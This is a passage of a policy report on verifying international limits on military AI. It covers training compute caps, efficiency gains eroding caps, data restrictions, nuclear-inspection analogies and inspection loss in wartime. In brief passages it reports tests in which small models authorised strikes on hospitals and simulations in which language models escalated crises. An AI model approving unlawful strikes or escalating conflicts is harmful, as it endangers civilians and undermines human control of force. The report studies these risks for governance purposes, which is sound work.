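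Most states have not accepted such a standard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) partly attributes the slow progress in Geneva to their insistence on "meaningful human control" as the dividing line. If a treaty used that phrase without defining it, inspectors could agree on everything in a record and still disagree about whether the state had complied.

The scheme would also have to cover more than the control station. The record starts shortly before the operator selects a target, but software at a headquarters may already have compiled the list he is working from. To check that stage, inspectors would need the headquarters' logs, which militaries have strong reasons to keep secret. If the headquarters sends the same target to a piloted aircraft, the scheme would not cover the attack, because Gubrud and Altmann designed it for uncrewed weapons.

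## Which military uses a limit on training could constrain

Sealed records cover only the attacks that a military records. A cap on training would work much earlier. If nobody has trained a model that can run a large cyber campaign by itself, no military can use one, and inspectors don't have to watch what the military does. How useful a cap is depends on which military uses need a model that doesn't exist yet, and on how long the cap can keep anyone from training one.

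### The capability ceiling

A treaty that stopped developers from training stronger models would leave the best existing model as the most capable one available for adaptation. Because adaptation rarely makes a model much more capable than its base, the treaty would also limit the capability of adapted models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement proposals, lists four treaty proposals with caps between 1e24 and 1e27 FLOP. A cap of 1e27 would probably have permitted every model now in known military use, while a cap of 1e24 would have ruled out even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

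The cap of 1e24 FLOP comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The treaty would also require developers to get approval for any training run above 1e22 FLOP and limit further training of an existing model to 1e23 FLOP.

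A ministry could adapt a model within these limits. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 100 million tokens takes about 2,400 times less compute than the limit on further training, and continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens would not need approval either. The limit would matter more to a military that wanted to train an agent by trial and error in millions of simulated battles, which can take far more compute.

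A cap on training leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they consider current models safe enough to keep. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5e24. Both are open-weight models, so armies could keep adapting them even after the treaty banned training similar models.

States could not realistically agree to delete such models either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a state could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it to others, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. The ceiling therefore can't be lower than the best model a military has already copied. Countries whose companies had trained the strongest closed models would also keep their lead, which gives the others a reason not to sign.

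Supporters of a training limit can reply that they want to prevent the next generation of models, not remove the current one. That is a good answer for cyber operations and complex planning, where stronger models are likely to make a large difference, but not for drone guidance, because training a target detector takes about 100,000 times less compute than the lowest proposed cap.

Scher and colleagues also want explicit exceptions for safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A network that finds pedestrians for a car can find them for a drone, so the exception would have to exclude weapons. Inspectors would then have to check how people use small models, which a cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

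A limit on training doesn't completely fix how capable a model can be, because developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Barnett warns that this could eventually make it necessary to monitor inference too. A military with thousands of chips could get more out of a model this way than a military with one server.

A cap also stops hospitals and laboratories from getting better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. States that worried only about military AI would probably not accept it, so any limit on military AI is more likely to be a side effect of a treaty with another purpose.

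### How progress in training methods erodes a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at a factor of 3 a year. Barnett gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60. The table starts from a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today and uses factors of 3 and 6. The factor of 6 is an illustrative faster case within Barnett's range, not a published estimate. The chip counts are for H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

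| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s | FLOP needed at 6× a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e26 | 29,000 | 1e26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3e25 | 9,600 | 1.7e25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1e25 | 3,200 | 2.8e24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7e24 | 1,070 | 4.6e23 | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2e24 | 360 | 7.7e22 | 22 |
| 5 | 4.1e23 | 120 | 1.3e22 | 4 |

At the slower rate, developers could train the model with less compute than the European threshold after a little over two years, and with less than 1e24 FLOP after a little over four. After five years, they would need 15 servers at the slower rate or half a server at the faster rate. Methods designed to find thousands of chips would miss either amount of hardware.

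These projections are very uncertain. At a factor of 60, the model would need only 1.3e17 FLOP after five years, less than a simple vehicle detector needs now. This is hard to believe, so either the rate can't last or it applies only to progress on something narrower than general capability. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A cap might slow progress by preventing researchers from testing new methods at large scale, but faster chips would have the opposite effect.

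Better training methods also allow more capable models under a fixed compute cap. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a 1e24 FLOP run five years from now will produce a model that would take about 2.4e26 FLOP to train today. To prevent this increase in capability, states would have to lower the cap every year and inspect ever smaller groups of chips.

The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If that limit also had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it would be below a single high-end gaming card within four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting the research itself, partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can do it.

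Baker and colleagues see verification mainly as a way to gain time, so that people can understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They don't expect limits on a fixed capability to hold indefinitely. Gaining time is also a more realistic aim for military AI. A three-year delay would give power companies time to repair their software, even though armies would still eventually get a better cyber agent.

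### Monitoring only military computing

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, propose that states monitor compute only in military AI development, to avoid restricting civilian AI. The monitoring would use shared infrastructure that resists tampering. They base the proposal on a hypothesis that compute is more closely related to particular risks in military applications than in AI generally. They have not tested this hypothesis, and they say the case for compute limits depends on the result of such a test.

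The research they call for would examine how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, but they don't describe a particular experiment. One possible design is:

1. Train models of the same type at five levels of compute from 1e19 to 1e23 FLOP, and repeat this with three different datasets.
2. Adapt all 15 models to the same military tasks using the same data.
3. Measure risks chosen in advance, such as how often a model approves an unlawful strike, mistakes civilians for combatants or escalates a simulated crisis.
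4. Measure civilian risks in the same 15 models, such as dangerous medical advice.
5. Calculate how well compute predicts each result.

Training the models would take about 3.3e23 FLOP, or just under 100 H100s running for 100 days, which a government laboratory could afford. The hypothesis would gain support if compute predicted the military risks clearly better than it predicted the civilian ones. If changing the dataset made as much difference as using ten times more compute, a compute limit would be a poor way to control the military risks. The experiment would still leave some doubt about frontier models, which take at least 100 times more compute than the largest model in the test.

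Larger models did better than small ones on the military decision tests described earlier, so compute seems to matter for capability. But it was the small models that frequently authorised strikes on hospitals. If more compute makes a model less likely to approve unlawful attacks, a limit on training could leave militaries with more dangerous software.

Fujimoto and Benz cite two studies of language models in simulated international crises. In one, all five models tended to escalate, and in the other, which tested 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the danger. The studies used finished commercial and open models that differed in many ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of compute.

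Even if the correlation were strong, inspectors who monitored only military sites would miss the largest models that armed forces use. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes Claude, which Anthropic trained as a commercial product. If inspectors also monitored companies' data centres, the proposal would become the general system it was meant to avoid.

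States could instead require a military to produce a training certificate for every model it adopts. This would cover commercial models without putting every company under military inspection, but it relies on the military to declare what it uses. The proposal would work best for large models that armed forces train from scratch, but most of the systems described earlier start from a model someone else trained.

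### Restricting the training data

A rule on training data could be closer to the military use than a rule on compute. Baker and colleagues include among their examples a rule against specialising frontier models for military purposes. To check compliance, a program on a secure chip could search the company's 20 trillion tokens for weapons data without showing them to the inspectors.

Deciding what to search for is difficult. Encyclopaedias, newspapers and history books all discuss weapons, and a model trained on none of them would be less useful to civilians. The rule would need either a precise list of forbidden material, such as targeting manuals and labelled drone footage, or a maximum share of military text.

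Small amounts of data would be hard to exclude in any case. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule that covers 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a developer can process the rest with little compute. For the company's model, the remaining 10 per cent is 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times as much data as the ministry's footage.

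Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, so their rule would mainly constrain a state that wanted to build a frontier model around military data from the start. That constraint could be worthwhile if such a model planned operations much better than an adapted civilian one, but there is little public evidence on whether it would.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate has focused on the wrong systems. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are not large general-purpose models, so thresholds designed for such models don't apply to them. Khlaaf and colleagues also observed in 2024 that almost no model had reached the American reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP, although militaries were already using commercial models. Frontier models have quite possibly passed it since, but the objection still applies to the smaller models that armies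 run on laptops and drones.

As an alternative, they want limits on personal and military data, and they want armed forces to document where the data in each system came from and who worked on it. They also want governments to examine whether militaries could develop models without building on commercial ones, and to extend restrictions on the sale of personal data to models trained on that data.

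These measures are meant to protect a country's own security, but some of them would also help foreign inspectors. Inspectors could compare records of data and labour with the finished system. If militaries used only separate models, inspectors would also know which models to examine. A dataset that links named people to their phones and homes is better evidence of a targeting system than any FLOP count, though the police might use the same dataset to make arrests.

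Khlaaf and colleagues know of no reliable way to prevent a trained model from revealing personal data, and they cite research in which attempts to remove a person's data from a model made that data easier to reconstruct. A separate military model could still make mistakes and leak information through its answers.

Verification would also be difficult because an intelligence service can collect personal data itself, which restrictions on companies would not prevent, and can copy a dataset as easily as a model. The proposal for separate models also conflicts with the rule in Baker and colleagues' list, which would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes. A large model that an army builds only for itself would fall under that rule. States would have to decide whether to keep military models separate or ban them.

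### What nuclear inspectors count

Under nuclear safeguards, the usual precedent for verifying AI limits, IAEA inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. Ansari describes how they combine these accounts with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. If material is missing, the state has to explain where it went, whatever it says about its plans, so inspectors don't need to discover its intentions.

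This works because every nuclear weapon needs one of these materials and they are very hard to produce. In this report's terms, the check has good coverage. AI chips have some of the same advantages, since they are expensive, inspectors can count them, and few factories make the most advanced ones. The comparison is reasonable for large training runs but fails for autonomous weapons, which can run on a small computer that anyone can buy.

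Material accounting also fails for a model's weights. If an operator secretly gives away 25 of its 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, an inspector can find the shortage by weighing what remains. If the company gives the ministry a copy of its 200-gigabyte model, it still has all 200 gigabytes, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The ministry can then make as many further copies as it likes.

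Ansari mentions that frontier models are large, which may make copying them somewhat easier to notice than copying smaller files. That might help a company detect a thief on its network, but it wouldn't help an inspector find a hard drive in a military base. Keeping weights encrypted on monitored chips could make them somewhat scarce, as uranium is, but only if nobody has already copied them.

Fujimoto and Benz rely mainly on the nuclear comparison, but they also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where verification has faced problems similar to those with AI. Many governments and companies can do the relevant research, most of it also has peaceful uses, and states have never agreed on a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

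That convention's record is discouraging. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Even in the nuclear case, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore be at least as useful for AI as better sensors.

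### Whether states would open military clusters

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for preventing violations at monitored sites, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include military data centres in any system for tracking chips. Even if those states obeyed the cap, their rivals couldn't confirm it. He expects similar resistance to inspections of classified research programmes.

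Exempting military sites would let a state break the cap while keeping every civilian data centre open to inspection. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 H100s in a closed military facility could reach 1e24 FLOP in six days, 1e25 in about two months and 1e26 in 19 months.

Nuclear agreements offer precedents both for exempting military programmes from inspection and for inspecting them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States, Russia and China, do not have to place their weapons programmes under IAEA safeguards. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted mutual inspections in the START I treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item covered by the treaty.

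A similar rule might be acceptable for AI servers. Inspectors at the gate could check any container big enough for a server and keep a count of the chips inside the site, without seeing what the military runs on them. This count would put an upper limit on the site's training compute. It would not reveal which models the military had, because model weights fit on a drive small enough to carry through the gate unchecked.

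The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger provision, which lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a short-notice inspection that the accused state may not refuse. Such a right would be valuable if a state were suspected of hiding a data centre. But Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria failed to comply with inspections and used chemical weapons, so a legal duty to admit inspectors does not guarantee access.

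States may also worry that an enemy could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues play down this danger because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because attacking a nuclear base risked nuclear war, whereas Iran has already attacked a commercial data centre in Bahrain.

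Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. For example, governments could declare how many AI chips their armed forces own before anyone negotiated access to the chips. Rivals could not verify the number at first, but they could compare it with chip sales and their own intelligence.

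### If inspections stop during a war

Inspectors can lose access quickly, as they did under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. The two countries had paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but compliance became much harder to confirm without inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026.

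The United States and Russia were not even at war with each other. AI inspections could end the same way if one party supplied weapons to another party's enemy. They might end even more easily, because armies use AI in daily operations, while neither side was using its nuclear weapons.

Inspectors would still know where the declared chips had been on their last visit, and intelligence agencies could still watch large sites for construction, heat and power use. Countries that make chips could stop exporting them. But all of this would become less useful as the state moved chips or developed its own supply, and it would provide little information about how the state was using its remaining chips.

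Chips that need a regular licence to keep working could in theory enforce a cap without inspectors. Ansari considers such licensing still at the research stage and expects strong objections from countries that import their chips. A military has good reason to reject hardware that its enemy could switch off. The time to build such controls may also be limited, since chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036 in Ansari's scenarios.

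The penalties would also be weaker against a state at war. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, but such a state may already be under sanctions. They also allow for stronger action to disrupt a dangerous AI project, which in wartime could mean attacking the data centre.

The cap's only remaining effect is to delay a violator while it catches up. The draft treaty lets states keep their chips to run existing models, and Scher and colleagues admit that this makes it easier to start a prohibited training run quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A state with 29,000 H100s already installed could reach 1e26 FLOP in 100 days, plus the time to prepare the data and fix failed attempts. In a war of a few months, its army might have to manage with the models it already had, but the war in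 Ukraine has lasted more than four years, long enough to train several new ones.
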